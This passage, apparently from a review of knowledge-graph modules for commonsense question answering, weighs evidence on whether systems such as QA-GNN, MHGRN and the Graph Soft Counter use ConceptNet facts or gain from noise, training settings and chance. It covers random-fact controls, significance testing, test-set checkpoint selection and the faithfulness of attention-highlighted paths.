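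These shortcuts mostly help the text encoder, which can learn a worker's style. GSC's graph score depends only on the matched concepts and their edges, so a worker's habits could help it only if they affected those concepts or edges, for example if the worker tended to write more detailed right answers. Geva and colleagues did not test graph modules.

Cui and colleagues argue that CommonsenseQA has no obvious word-matching shortcut. They measured how often each word in a question appears alongside the answer in Wikipedia, and the source concept was among the top words only 1.85% of the time. If they didn't exclude words like "the", which appear alongside everything, that figure would be low anyway. More convincingly, only 15.78% of the pairs of source concept and answer in their test questions also occur in the training data, so a model can't do well just by memorising pairs.

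### Is counting a use of knowledge?

There is a reasonable case that counting edges uses the graph's knowledge. *A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base* (2020) describes the graph as a set of assertions, and an edge of a particular type exists only because a person or a dictionary recorded that relation. If the number of edges between two concepts reflects how closely related they are, then a count summarises what many people know. The full GSC system also looks up specific concepts. Before it counts anything, it has to check whether ConceptNet links *child* to *schoolroom*, and deleting that link would lower the score for "schoolroom".

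On the other hand, the trained part of GSC has no information about which concepts an edge joins, so it can't represent a particular fact or determine whether that fact is relevant to the question. One CommonsenseQA question asks where you would *not* want a fox, and the answer is a hen house. Removing "not" would change the answer, but unless the system matches "not" as a concept, every graph score would stay the same and only the text score could reflect the change.

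Both arguments describe GSC correctly but differ over what should count as using knowledge. GSC uses recorded facts as evidence that concepts are related, but it can't use the content of a particular fact to work out an answer. The earlier modules were claimed to reason from the content of facts, and GSC's success doesn't support that claim.

### Multi-hop reasoning

Each CommonsenseQA question began with a single edge between its source concept and its right answer, so a module can find that connection without passing through a third concept. It therefore makes sense that GSC did best on this benchmark with only the concepts named in the question and answer choice. Designers often said that their modules could do multi-hop reasoning, which means combining two or more facts in a chain. A higher score on CommonsenseQA is not evidence of such reasoning over the graph, even if the module is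 capable of it.

The questions may still take several steps to answer. Talmor and colleagues examined 100 of them and found that people needed an average of 1.75 kinds of commonsense skill, such as knowing where things are or what causes what. The text encoder may handle some of these steps without the graph.

OpenBookQA should be a better test because its questions are meant to combine two facts. In a sample of 100, Mihaylov and colleagues found that 21 didn't need the science fact, while the rest needed an average of 1.16 facts besides it. GSC outscored the multi-hop modules here too, again using only concepts named in the question and answer choice. But Wang and colleagues reported the effect of adding intermediate concepts only for CommonsenseQA. A module that can follow chains might benefit from intermediate concepts on OpenBookQA, where, for example, metal connects a steel spoon to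 heat.

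## If the facts are not the cause, what else could raise accuracy?

An edge count ignores what the facts mean, but it still comes from the graph. A model with a graph module could also beat its no-graph baseline for reasons unrelated to the graph. The extra input might act as helpful noise during training, or the two models might have had different training settings. The gain might also be due to chance, or to how researchers chose the score they reported.

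### Random facts and noise

Fu and colleagues tested whether the content of added facts matters in five language models: ERNIE, K-BERT, KnowBert, LUKE and KeBioLM. These models find names in a text that match entities in a knowledge graph, then add information about those entities. For example, K-BERT attaches triples to the sentence as text, while ERNIE merges a vector for each entity with the vectors of the words that mention it.

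The researchers trained and tested each model with matched facts, then with facts drawn at random from the graph. For three of the models, they also tried Gaussian noise, which is random numbers from a bell curve. Each figure below is an average over five runs, except those for no added facts, which come from earlier papers. The scores are accuracy for KnowBert and F1 for the other models. F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds.

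| Model and task | No added facts | Matched facts | Random facts | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE, classifying entities (Open Entity) | 73.56 | 75.33 | 75.37 | 75.07 |
| K-BERT, finding medical names | 92.5 | 94.00 | 93.89 | 93.79 |
| K-BERT, finding financial names | 86.1 | 87.49 | 87.35 | 87.15 |
| LUKE, answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 90.9 | 92.34 | 92.39 | 92.33 |
| KeBioLM, finding disease names | 84.7 | 87.96 | 88.57 | – |
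| KnowBert, comparing word senses | – | 69.53 | 69.25 | – |
| ERNIE, classifying relations (FewRel) | 84.89 | 87.87 | 85.62 | – |

Matched facts were less than one point better than random ones, and sometimes slightly worse, in every case except the last, FewRel, where they were 2.25 points better. Fu and colleagues suspect that this is because the facts revealed the answers. The task is to name the relation between two entities. ERNIE's entity vectors come from a method that makes the difference between two entities' vectors approximate the vector of their relation, so ERNIE could find the answer by subtraction. That would still mean ERNIE can use matched facts when they contain the answer in a convenient form.

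Another experiment changed only the facts given to a trained ERNIE model at test time. On TACRED, another relation dataset, more than 99.6% of the model's predictions were the same with random facts as with matched ones. This is stronger evidence than equal average scores, because individual answers can change while the average stays the same.

Only one of the study's twelve datasets, SQuAD, involves question answering. It supplies a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer, so outside facts may be of little use. None of the five models has a graph module that processes a subgraph for each answer choice. For models that do, the closest test is Aglionby and Teufel's, in which retraining with subgraphs from other questions hardly changed accuracy.

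### Can noise help a model learn?

Fu and colleagues suggest that added facts may work as data augmentation, which means altering the training examples so that a model finds it harder to memorise them. A simple case shows how noise can do this. Suppose a linear model predicts y from an input x using weights w, and training adds random noise ε, with mean zero and variance σ², to every number in x. The expected squared error is

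$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-w\cdot(x+\varepsilon))^2\big] = (y-w\cdot x)^2+\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The second term penalises large weights, so the model is less likely to fit accidental patterns in its training data.

This works less well if the noise arrives in a separate vector, as it would from most graph modules. If the prediction is w·t + u·g, where t is the text vector and g is pure noise, the penalty becomes σ²‖u‖². This penalty pushes u towards zero but doesn't affect the text weights w, so the model learns to ignore the noise. A classifier with hidden layers mixes the two vectors, so noise could still affect what it learns from the text, at least early in training.

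There is little evidence for augmentation. On Open Entity, matched facts, random facts and noise all reduced the gap between ERNIE's loss on the training data and on the development data, a sign of less overfitting. Fu and colleagues call the hypothesis "perhaps wild" and say there may be other explanations.

ERNIE and LUKE had already learned from matched facts in pretraining, which the experiment did not change. LUKE also starts from RoBERTa, a stronger text encoder than the BERT-large baseline in the table. Either difference could make a model more accurate than its baseline, even if the noise did not help.

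Taking baselines from earlier papers adds to the uncertainty. When Fu and colleagues ran ERNIE with matched facts on TACRED, its scores averaged 63.8, below the published scores of 68.0 for ERNIE and 66.0 for plain BERT.

If a graph module helps only during training, the finished model should keep its advantage without the graph. Raman and colleagues' test with a zero vector rules out this explanation for CommonsenseQA, but on OpenBookQA, MHGRN kept most of its gain. Mihaylov and colleagues' OpenBookQA also has fewer training questions (4,957, compared with 8,500 in the in-house CommonsenseQA split), which makes overfitting a greater risk, so the module may help there by reducing it. But better training settings would produce the same pattern. Training the same system with noise in place of the graph, and again with no module, would help to separate these two explanations.

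### A smaller graph as a remedy

Fu and colleagues think models treat matched facts as noise because the graphs are too large and complicated to learn from during fine-tuning. ERNIE's graph, for example, has more than 5 million entities. In their experiments, adding more triples for each name in a text generally reduced the advantage of matched facts over random ones.

Their remedy is to add one short, general fact about each name, using types from Wikidata and concepts from WordNet, a dictionary-like database with about 117,000 concepts. For example, a sentence about the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat ends with the note "(Grumpy Cat cat animal)". They gave these notes to BERT and again compared matched facts with random ones.

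| Dataset | BERT, no added facts | Matched concepts | Random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FewRel | 84.89 | 87.34 (±0.06) | 83.43 (±0.62) |
| TACRED | 66.00 | 66.54 (±1.36) | 61.04 (±8.84) |
| Open Entity | 73.56 | 75.47 (±0.44) | 75.09 (±0.53) |

The FewRel result is good evidence that BERT can use the matched notes. Part of the 3.9-point difference arose because random notes pushed the score below that of BERT with no notes, whereas helpful noise would have raised it. The 5.5-point difference on TACRED is less convincing because the runs with random notes varied so much. On Open Entity, the difference is still less than half a point.

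It is also unclear whether pruning the graph caused the improvement. ERNIE had already scored 87.87 on FewRel with its full graph. In a small trial, ChatGPT gave 46 correct answers out of 50 with the concept notes and 44 without them, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Random neighbours and training settings

Researchers found something similar in knowledge-graph completion, where a model predicts the missing entity in a fact such as (dog, HasA, ?). Many of these models use a graph neural network to update each entity's vector from its neighbours before scoring the candidates. In *Rethinking Graph Convolutional Networks in Knowledge Graph Completion*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) replaced the neighbours with random entities. They measured mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the right entity always comes first. On a benchmark of general facts, adding a graph neural network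 to a simple model raised its score from 27.9 to 34.2. The score was still 33.6 with random neighbours and 33.5 with none.

The researchers attribute the gain to a learned transformation that the network applies to each vector, which helps as long as different entities still have different vectors. To test this, they stopped the network from using an entity's own vector and drew the random neighbours from smaller and smaller pools, which made the entities harder to tell apart. The model then scored lower than it did without the network.

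This explanation doesn't transfer directly to question answering. In graph completion, the same entities appear in training and testing, so an entity's random neighbours can help the model identify it. The model is also still trained to predict the true facts, so those facts continue to shape its vectors. A random subgraph attached to a new question offers neither advantage. Still, the experiment shows that adding a graph neural network can help even when the neighbours it uses are meaningless.

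Li, Shomer and colleagues (2022), in *Are Message Passing Neural Networks Really Helpful for Knowledge Graph Completion?*, also found that random edges made little difference and that training choices mattered much more. One model's score on a graph of word meanings fell from 47.2 to 32.9 when training compared each true fact with 10 false ones instead of every possible false one.

Training choices could also explain part of the gain from adding a graph module. Yasunaga and colleagues chose QA-GNN's settings from four batch sizes, five learning rates for the text encoder and four for the graph module, which makes 80 possible combinations. A baseline without a graph module would have only 20 combinations to search from the same options. If a baseline gets a narrower search, its text encoder may end up less well trained, and readers will credit the graph module with the difference.

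### How much could be chance?

A test set is only a sample of the questions that its creators could have asked. If a model would answer a share p of all such questions correctly, the standard error of its score on N of them is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

A score of 65% on OpenBookQA's 500 test questions has a standard error of 2.1 points. A score of 69% on the 1,241 in-house CommonsenseQA questions has a standard error of 1.3 points.

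*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the standard error of the difference between two separate scores:

$$\text{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2}$$

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error, because chance alone would produce one that large only 5% of the time. The table applies this formula to the published gains over the no-graph baseline. GSC (Graph Soft Counter) is the edge counter described earlier.

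| System and test | Gain (points) | Standard error of the gain | Gain ÷ standard error | Spread between the system's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KagNet, CommonsenseQA | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.2 | ±0.8 |
| MHGRN, CommonsenseQA | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 | ±0.8 |
| QA-GNN, CommonsenseQA | 4.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | ±0.9 |
| GSC, CommonsenseQA | 5.8 | 1.8 | 3.2 | ±0.4 |
| MHGRN, OpenBookQA | 2.1 | 3.0 | 0.7 | ±1.2 |
| QA-GNN, OpenBookQA | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | ±2.8 |
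| GSC, OpenBookQA | 5.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 | ±0.8 |
| QA-GNN, OpenBookQA with AristoRoBERTa | 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.7 | ±1.6 |
| GSC, OpenBookQA with AristoRoBERTa | 8.3 | 2.4 | 3.5 | ±0.5 |

By this measure, QA-GNN's and GSC's gains on CommonsenseQA are probably real. On OpenBookQA, only GSC's gain with AristoRoBERTa is clearly more than chance. These standard errors are rough and probably a little too large, because the published scores are averages over several runs.

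MHGRN's gain on CommonsenseQA looked large compared with the spread between its runs, but this only partly rules out luck. Every run uses the same test questions, so if those questions happen to suit MHGRN, all of its runs benefit.

Testing more systems also makes it more likely that at least one will appear better by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) considers four equally good models, which make six pairs. If each pair is tested separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false difference is up to 26%, and was about 19% in a simulation. Yasunaga and colleagues compared six graph modules with the same baseline. In a single comparison, a gain as large as QA-GNN's on CommonsenseQA would occur by chance about 1% of the time. Multiplying by six to account for all the comparisons, a common and cautious correction, raises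 that to about 6%.

### Comparing the same questions

When both models answer the same questions, the formula for separate scores overstates how much chance could affect the difference between their scores. Some questions are easier than others for both models. If a test happens to include many easy ones, both scores rise and the difference hardly changes, but the formula treats the two scores as if they varied independently.

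*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends calculating the standard error from the difference on each question. Suppose that only model A answers b questions correctly and only model B answers c correctly. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/N, and its standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, do not count toward b or c. Suppose QA-GNN correctly answers 158 CommonsenseQA questions that RoBERTa misses, and RoBERTa correctly answers 100 that QA-GNN misses. QA-GNN's gain is still 4.7 points, but the standard error falls from 1.8 to 1.3 points, so the gain is 3.6 times its standard error.

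These counts are invented, but published results give an idea of the real scale. Based on the overlap that Wang and colleagues report between two runs of GSC, there were probably about 136 questions that only one run got right. MHGRN's gain of about 30 questions over RoBERTa would be statistically significant if there were fewer than about 235 questions that only one of those two models got right. That is quite possible, so the published percentages alone can't show whether the gain is real.

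GSC's lead of 1.1 points over QA-GNN could easily be chance. Even if the two models disagreed on only 136 questions, the standard error would be 0.9 points.

### Choosing a checkpoint with the test set

A model's accuracy goes up and down during training, and researchers usually save a copy, or checkpoint, at regular intervals. They should pick the checkpoint that does best on the development questions and then report its test score. If they instead pick the checkpoint with the highest test score, some of that score is likely to come from luck on the test questions.

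Wang and colleagues found that QA-GNN's original OpenBookQA score came from choosing checkpoints on the test set. They used the training records Yasunaga and colleagues had published to work out what the scores would have been if the checkpoints had been chosen in the usual way.

| Training run | Checkpoint chosen on test questions | Checkpoint chosen on development questions |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70.20 | 70.20 |
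| Second | 69.60 | 64.80 |
| Third | 71.80 | 68.40 |
| Average | 70.53 (±1.14) | 67.80 (±2.75) |

The correction cut QA-GNN's gain over RoBERTa from 5.7 points to 3.0. The original method also made the runs look much more consistent than they were. In the second run, the corrected score is 24 questions lower and equals RoBERTa's average with no graph.

Wang and colleagues call this a "small error", and Yasunaga and colleagues now give the corrected score in their paper. But the error affects which system appears better, because QA-GNN's original score was 0.2 points above GSC's.

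## On which questions does the graph make a difference?

A graph that adds little on average might still help with some questions and mislead the model on others. A system that used the graph only when it helped would then do better than one that always used it or never did. *SalKG* attempts to build such a system. On the in-house CommonsenseQA test, one of its experiments compares BERT alone with BERT plus PathGen, a module that uses paths between question and answer concepts.

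| Outcome | Share of questions | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 46.0% | 571 |
| Only the graph model right | 10.6% | 132 |
| Only BERT right | 9.4% | 117 |
| Both models wrong | 33.9% | 421 |

The graph model got 132 questions right that the model without the graph got wrong, and 117 wrong that the other model got right. Its net gain of 15 questions is about as large as the standard error. The graph may not have caused all 249 differences, since two runs of Wang and colleagues' edge counter, with the same design and graph, probably differed in this way on about 136 questions. Comparing two runs of BERT alone would show how much of the disagreement comes from training rather than from the graph.

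### Labelling helpful graphs and helpful facts

*SalKG* uses two kinds of label. A coarse label records whether the whole subgraph for an answer choice was helpful. To produce it, the researchers train one model with the graph and one without, then compare the probabilities that the two models give to the choice x:

$$s(x)=\begin{cases}p_{\text{graph}}(x)-p_{\text{text}}(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is right}\\ p_{\text{text}}(x)-p_{\text{graph}}(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is wrong}\end{cases}$$

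The subgraph counts as helpful if s is above 0.01. Each answer choice gets its own label, so the graph can be helpful for one choice and harmful for another in the same question.

A fine label does the same for one part of the subgraph. A part is a node in MHGRN and a path in PathGen and the Relation Network. One method removes the part and measures how far the answer choice's probability falls. Another estimates the effect from the model's gradients. The highest scores go to the parts that most raise the probability of the right choice or most lower the probability of a wrong one. The top 10% count as helpful.

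These labels measure a fact's influence on a model, not whether the fact is relevant. If a module only counted edges, a path could be labeled helpful just because it added to the count.

### When the labels are known

To measure how much the labels could help, the researchers gave them to the models at test time. Producing the labels requires the right answers, so the method can't be used in practice and its results are an upper bound. The table gives test accuracy with RoBERTa-large. It uses the best of three runs of the ordinary models, and fine labels from the removal method.

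| System | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | CommonsenseQA, Relation Network | OpenBookQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, Relation Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 70.6 | 70.6 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Ordinary graph model | 73.3 | 71.1 | 69.8 | 70.2 |
| Coarse labels known | 81.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 | 79.0 |
| Fine labels known | 88.0 | 68.4 | 71.2 | 61.4 |
| Both known | 98.6 | 95.3 | 89.6 | 80.6 |

A score of 98.6% on CommonsenseQA is well above human performance, which suggests that the labels give away answers. It is easy to see how the coarse ones do. Suppose that "schoolroom" is right, and the models give these invented probabilities:

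| Choice | Graph model | Text model | Probability the labels select |
|---|---|---|---|
| schoolroom | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| library | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| office building | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

Both models are wrong, but the combined system is right because the labels select the higher of their two probabilities for the right choice and the lower for each wrong choice. This also happened in practice with BERT and PathGen, where at least one model was right on 66.1% of the questions but the system with coarse labels scored 68.6%.

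Two models that used no graph would also gain from labels like these. Even the simpler method of picking whichever of the edge counter's two runs was right would score about 80%. The upper bound is therefore weak evidence of how often ConceptNet has a useful fact.

### When the model has to predict the labels

In practice, the system has to learn from labels on the training questions. It minimises the usual loss for wrong answers plus a weighted penalty for predicting the labels badly. There are three versions:

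- The coarse version trains a selector with the same design as the graph model. For each choice, the selector gives a weight ŷ between 0 and 1, and the system's output is ŷ times the graph model's prediction plus 1 − ŷ times the text model's.
- The fine version trains the graph module's attention to match the labels for nodes or paths.
- The hybrid version uses a selector to combine the fine version with the text model.

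As controls, the researchers trained the same systems with random labels. The scores below are again for RoBERTa-large, now averaged over several runs.

| System | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | CommonsenseQA, Relation Network | OpenBookQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, Relation Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 69.65 | 69.65 | 68.73 | 68.73 |
| Ordinary graph model | 73.14 | 71.37 | 68.87 | 66.80 |
| Average of those two models' predictions | 72.15 | 71.15 | 68.53 | 69.40 |
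| Coarse | 73.64 | 73.11 | 69.93 | 71.29 |
| Coarse, random labels | 71.06 | 69.06 | 68.11 | 65.02 |
| Fine | 70.00 | 71.64 | 64.82 | 62.29 |
| Fine, random labels | 73.09 | 69.08 | 57.60 | 48.53 |
| Hybrid | 73.37 | 74.13 | 70.20 | 70.47 |

The hybrid version with the Relation Network had the largest gain on CommonsenseQA, 2.76 points, or about 34 questions. The researchers tested the best version against the best alternative in eleven settings, including some on a third benchmark, CODAH. Only two differences were significant at the 5% level, both with RoBERTa and the Relation Network. These tests account for random variation between training runs, but not for variation due to the choice of test questions.

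Coarse labels seem to contain some information, because they beat random labels in all four columns. They also beat a rule that labeled a subgraph helpful if it had more question and answer concepts than average. With MHGRN on CommonsenseQA, that rule scored 72.15%. So the selector was probably learning more than how many concepts the system had matched.

Fine labels would be better evidence that a model uses particular facts, but they mostly lowered accuracy. With MHGRN on CommonsenseQA, the fine version scored three points lower than the same system with random labels. The researchers think the fine version overfits because it has to pick out useful nodes or paths even when nothing in the graph is useful.

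It is also hard to tell what makes a subgraph helpful. With BERT and MHGRN, helpful subgraphs averaged 126 nodes with 9.9 edges per node, and harmful ones averaged 121 nodes with 9.8 edges per node. The similarity is slight evidence against the idea that more links help. But the model could still benefit from counting links, because these averages ignore relation types and don't compare the answer choices within each question. If many of the "helpful" and "harmful" labels reflect chance differences between two trained models, no property of the graph would predict them well.

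### Scrambling the graph

The researchers also measured accuracy on CommonsenseQA after shuffling either the relation labels of all the edges in ConceptNet or which concept each node stands for. All 48 scores with a shuffled graph are lower than the matching score with the original. The researchers write that the models with altered graphs "outperform" the others, but this is probably a slip, since they then describe one version as slightly worse with shuffled labels.

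The table gives each system's gain over the text model in percentage points, averaged over the six combinations of two text encoders and three graph modules.

| Graph | Ordinary graph model | Coarse | Fine | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.2 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| Relation labels shuffled | −0.4 | 2.8 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Concepts shuffled | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.2 | −0.7 |

For the ordinary graph models, shuffling the relation labels removed the whole gain. Raman and colleagues had found the same with BERT-Base, and this result extends the finding to RoBERTa-large and PathGen. It is good evidence against the text-only hypothesis on CommonsenseQA, and against the idea that only the pattern of links matters. Like the earlier test, it doesn't show whether the models use the graph's facts or just the counts of relation types.

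Shuffling the concepts could distinguish these possibilities if each subgraph kept its edges and only the concepts' vectors moved, because a model that only counts edges would be unaffected. But if the researchers shuffled the concepts before retrieving the subgraphs, the question about a desk would get edges that belong to unrelated concepts, and the edge counts would change too. The description of the test fits either procedure. It also doesn't specify whether the models were trained on the shuffled graphs or given them only at test time, in which case the unfamiliar input could have caused some of the drop in performance.

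The coarse version kept about two thirds of its gain with shuffled relation labels, so much of that gain doesn't depend on ConceptNet having the right labels. The coarse version can ignore the graph, which would explain why it doesn't fall below the text model, but not why it stays almost three points above it. Combining two separately trained models may help in itself, but the hybrid version also combines two models, and it lost its whole gain.

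### Negation, altered questions and less training data

Developers have also said that the graph should be most useful on certain kinds of question, such as those with negation. Yasunaga and colleagues report that QA-GNN beat RoBERTa by 4.6 points on these questions, while earlier graph models beat RoBERTa by only 0.6. But QA-GNN's gain on the whole CommonsenseQA test was 4.7 points, so it helped no more with negation than with other questions. Even if its lead over the earlier graph models on negation isn't due to chance, it could mean only that those models had trouble with negation.

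A gain on negated questions is also weak evidence that the module uses facts. QA-GNN could combine the negation in the text with facts from the graph, but a better-trained text encoder could produce the same gain, and so might an edge count that helped equally on all questions. Scrambling the graph for only the negated questions would show whether the gain depends on the graph.

Yasunaga and colleagues also claim that QA-GNN correctly handles questions with one entity replaced by another. Replacing an entity changes the text as well as the subgraph, so a model that used only the text could change its answer too.

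Another idea is that graphs help most when there are few training questions. *SalKG* compares RoBERTa, RoBERTa with MHGRN, and the coarse version after training on 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or all of the CommonsenseQA training data. The coarse version scored highest at every size. This result is equally consistent with models using the graph's facts and with the rival explanations. The text encoder doesn't have to learn facts from examples if they are in the graph, but a model that only counts edges also has very few values to learn, and anything that reduces overfitting helps more when data is scarce. The experiment would be more informative if it included a scrambled graph at each size.

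### Matching the graph to the benchmark

Bauer and Bansal took a different approach in their experiments with BERT. They kept each trained model the same and tested it with and without the facts. The experiments also covered PIQA, a benchmark of two-choice questions about physical tasks.

| Benchmark and source of facts | BERT, no facts | Facts in training and testing | Facts in training only |
|---|---|---|---|
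| SocialIQA, ATOMIC | 38.1 | 42.9 | 40.5 |
| MCScript2.0, ATOMIC | 80.3 | 83.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA, ConceptNet | 49.0 | 64.5 | 66.4 |
| PIQA, WikiHow | 53.5 | 68.3 | 69.0 |
| PIQA, ATOMIC | 50.6 | 61.2 | 64.9 |

The large gains on PIQA are poor evidence that the facts mattered. All three models did better without the facts at test time. Training with ATOMIC, which is about social events, raised accuracy by 14 points when its facts were absent at test time. The baselines were also close to the 50% expected from guessing, so BERT may have failed to learn from these subsets of the data without the extra text.

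On SocialIQA and MCScript2.0, the models did better when the facts were present, as we would expect if they used them. On SocialIQA, half of the gain remained without the facts, so training accounted for that half. Bauer and Bansal judged that ATOMIC supplied the right knowledge for 66% of a sample of SocialIQA questions and ConceptNet for 18%, which fits ATOMIC's better results there. But BERT read these facts as words, so we can't tell from these results what a graph module does with edges.

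### Choosing better facts from ConceptNet

Aglionby and Teufel (2022), in *Identifying relevant common sense information in knowledge graphs*, tested graph modules directly by replacing the usual shortest-path retrieval while leaving MHGRN and QA-GNN unchanged. A separate model ranked ConceptNet's triples by how likely each was to belong in an explanation of the answer. They then built subgraphs from the top triples, with or without extra edges connecting them to the question, or used the rankings to choose better paths.

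| Subgraph | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | CommonsenseQA, QA-GNN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, QA-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (RoBERTa only) | 69.53 | 69.53 | 62.07 | 62.07 |
| Usual method, best of five sizes | 69.48 | 70.32 | 67.73 | 67.07 |
| Top-ranked triples only | 69.76 | 69.92 | 62.73 | 64.47 |
| Best result with ranking | 69.97 | 70.64 | 65.47 | 66.33 |

On CommonsenseQA, ranking added less than half a point, or four to six questions. Aglionby and Teufel call the improvement significant, but a difference this small could easily disappear on a different set of questions. The graph also helped little without ranking, as QA-GNN with the usual subgraphs scored only 0.8 points above RoBERTa, far less than the 4.7 points its designers had reported.

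The usual method beat ranking on OpenBookQA, where ranking should have worked best because the ranking model had learned from science questions. The comparison favored the usual method by using the subgraph size that gave MHGRN its best score, 67.7%, when other sizes gave scores as low as 63.5%. Even so, the top-ranked triples raised MHGRN's score by less than a point when they were not required to connect to the question. If the ranking was sound, relevant facts alone were not enough, and the links to the question and answer mattered more.

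*Subgraph Retrieval Enhanced by Graph-Text Alignment for Commonsense Question Answering* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also replaces the retrieval method. But its system, SEPTA, trains the graph network to match a text encoder and adds retrieved facts to the question as text, so we can't tell from its accuracy what effect better subgraphs had.

### Four graphs, one module

The best evidence that the choice of graph can matter comes from an experiment that made the text encoder less useful. In *Knowledge graphs for common-sense scientific question answering*, Aglionby and Teufel (2021) tested QA-GNN with four graphs on WorldTree, a set of four-choice science questions that comes with tables of the facts needed to answer them. They made two of the graphs from these tables, one partly by hand, called MOntCS, and one automatically. The other two were ConceptNet and TupleKB, a collection of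 science facts extracted from text.

QA-GNN was trained in three forms: as designed, without the text vector in the final score, and without that vector and with the language model frozen. In the last form, only the graph network could learn, though it still received the frozen model's representation of the question.

| Graph | QA-GNN as designed | No text vector in the final score | Language model also frozen |
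|---|---|---|---|
| MOntCS | 62.7 | 56.5 | 46.9 |
| WorldTree tables, automatic | 55.8 | 49.1 | 35.1 |
| TupleKB | 60.6 | 54.0 | 21.2 |
| ConceptNet | 61.7 | 54.7 | 29.9 |

Replacing ConceptNet with a graph made for these questions added one point to the score of QA-GNN as designed, and 17 points when its language model was frozen. The choice between these two graphs therefore had a large effect only when the language model couldn't adapt to the task.

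Better facts may not account for all 17 points. MOntCS and the automatic graph came from the same tables, yet MOntCS scored almost 12 points higher, so the arrangement of facts in a graph matters too. MOntCS also concentrates on the concepts in these questions, which could give right answers more links or more useful types of link. An edge counter could exploit that without using the meaning of any particular fact.

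Aglionby and Teufel also retrained the frozen form without each of five families of relations in MOntCS in turn. Accuracy fell in four cases but rose when they removed taxonomic relations, such as one thing being a kind of another. Removing the relations between verbs and their participants deleted about as many edges and lowered accuracy, so the total number of edges can't explain both results. The types of relation could explain them, as could the pattern of links, which became more tightly clustered in one case and less in the other.

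This experiment may help to explain a much larger gain reported in Aglionby's 2025 Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Selective contrastive explanations using knowledge graphs for commonsense question answering*. Aglionby scores facts by whether they appear in explanations of comparable questions. The abstract reports "up to a 39% higher accuracy over the standard method" without defining that method. It is probably the shortest-path retrieval used as the baseline in 2022, and the 39% is probably relative, so a rise from 30% to about 42% would qualify. An increase of that size would be surprising in an ordinary QA-GNN, given the 2022 results, but not in a model that depends mainly on its graph.

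If the module and its training were the same, a gain that large would mean that the choice of facts affected the answers. Running the Graph Soft Counter on the same subgraphs would help show how. If the counter gained as much from the better-chosen facts, their effect on edge counts would be enough to explain the improvement.

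## Do the highlighted paths explain the answer?

Even when a graph improves the answers, the paths a system displays may not be the reason. The KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN papers use attention weights to pick out paths or links as explanations. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a person, and faithful if it shows what led the model to its answer. It can be one without being the other. Aglionby and Teufel argue that developers need faithfulness first, because a strange but faithful explanation shows them that something in the model may need to change. A sensible path that had no influence on the answer would mislead them.

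### How people rated the paths

Raman and colleagues tested whether people find the highlighted paths plausible. They sampled 30 questions that MHGRN had answered correctly from the CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA test sets, and took the path with the highest attention weight for each answer choice. Three people rated every path for readability (whether it makes sense) and usability (whether it is relevant to the question and answer choice), and a majority vote settled each rating on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers did this for the original ConceptNet and for the graph from RL-RR, the learned method that gives edges implausible relation types while trying to preserve accuracy.

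| Graph | CommonsenseQA, readability | CommonsenseQA, usability | OpenBookQA, readability | OpenBookQA, usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.360 | 0.081 | 0.357 | 0.111 |
| Corrupted by RL-RR | 0.353 | 0.115 | 0.199 | 0.100 |

In one question, James decides not to print his cards because he wants to be more personal, and the reader has to say what type of cards he chose instead. The path from the original graph is (print, Antonym, handwritten), which the raters found fully readable. The corrupted graph gives (print, NotDesires, handwritten), which got zero for both readability and usability. The two paths join the same concepts and differ only in the label. (The paper prints a usability of 2.0 for the first path, which isn't possible on a scale from 0 to 1. It may be a misprint or a score from before some conversion.)

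The usability scores are low partly because the raters saw a path for every answer choice, so on CommonsenseQA four out of five paths led to a wrong answer. If no path to a wrong answer counted as usable, even perfect paths to the right answers would average only 0.2. The score of 0.081 would then mean that about 40% of the paths to right answers were usable. The same calculation gives about 44% for OpenBookQA. This is the most favourable interpretation, because raters may have counted some paths to wrong answers as usable. For example, (desk, AtLocation, library) is relevant to "library" even when "library" is wrong. Separate scores for right and wrong choices would show how often this happened, but Raman and colleagues report only the combined scores.

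The raters also agreed only slightly more than expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa was 0.19, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Their judgements of which paths were good are therefore unreliable, and small differences in the table are not worth interpreting. Raters can still agree on most paths when kappa is low. If they had answered only yes or no and said yes to 10% of the paths, they would have agreed 82% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.19 would correspond to agreement of about 85%.

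Oddly, corrupting the graph nearly halved readability on OpenBookQA but left it unchanged on CommonsenseQA, although the edges became about equally implausible in both. Raman and colleagues suggest that because CommonsenseQA's questions come from ConceptNet, even a corrupted subgraph is likely to overlap with them. That could explain why the paths remained relevant, but not why they remained as readable, since whether *print* can fail to desire *handwritten* doesn't depend on the question. With so few questions, the difference may be due to chance.

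A right answer doesn't show that MHGRN used the highlighted path. Its text encoder alone scored almost as well on CommonsenseQA, so MHGRN could probably have answered most of the questions in Raman and colleagues' user study from the text. This weakens their inference that people and models process the graph quite differently, which relies on the claim that MHGRN "successfully utilizes all KG paths in this user study".

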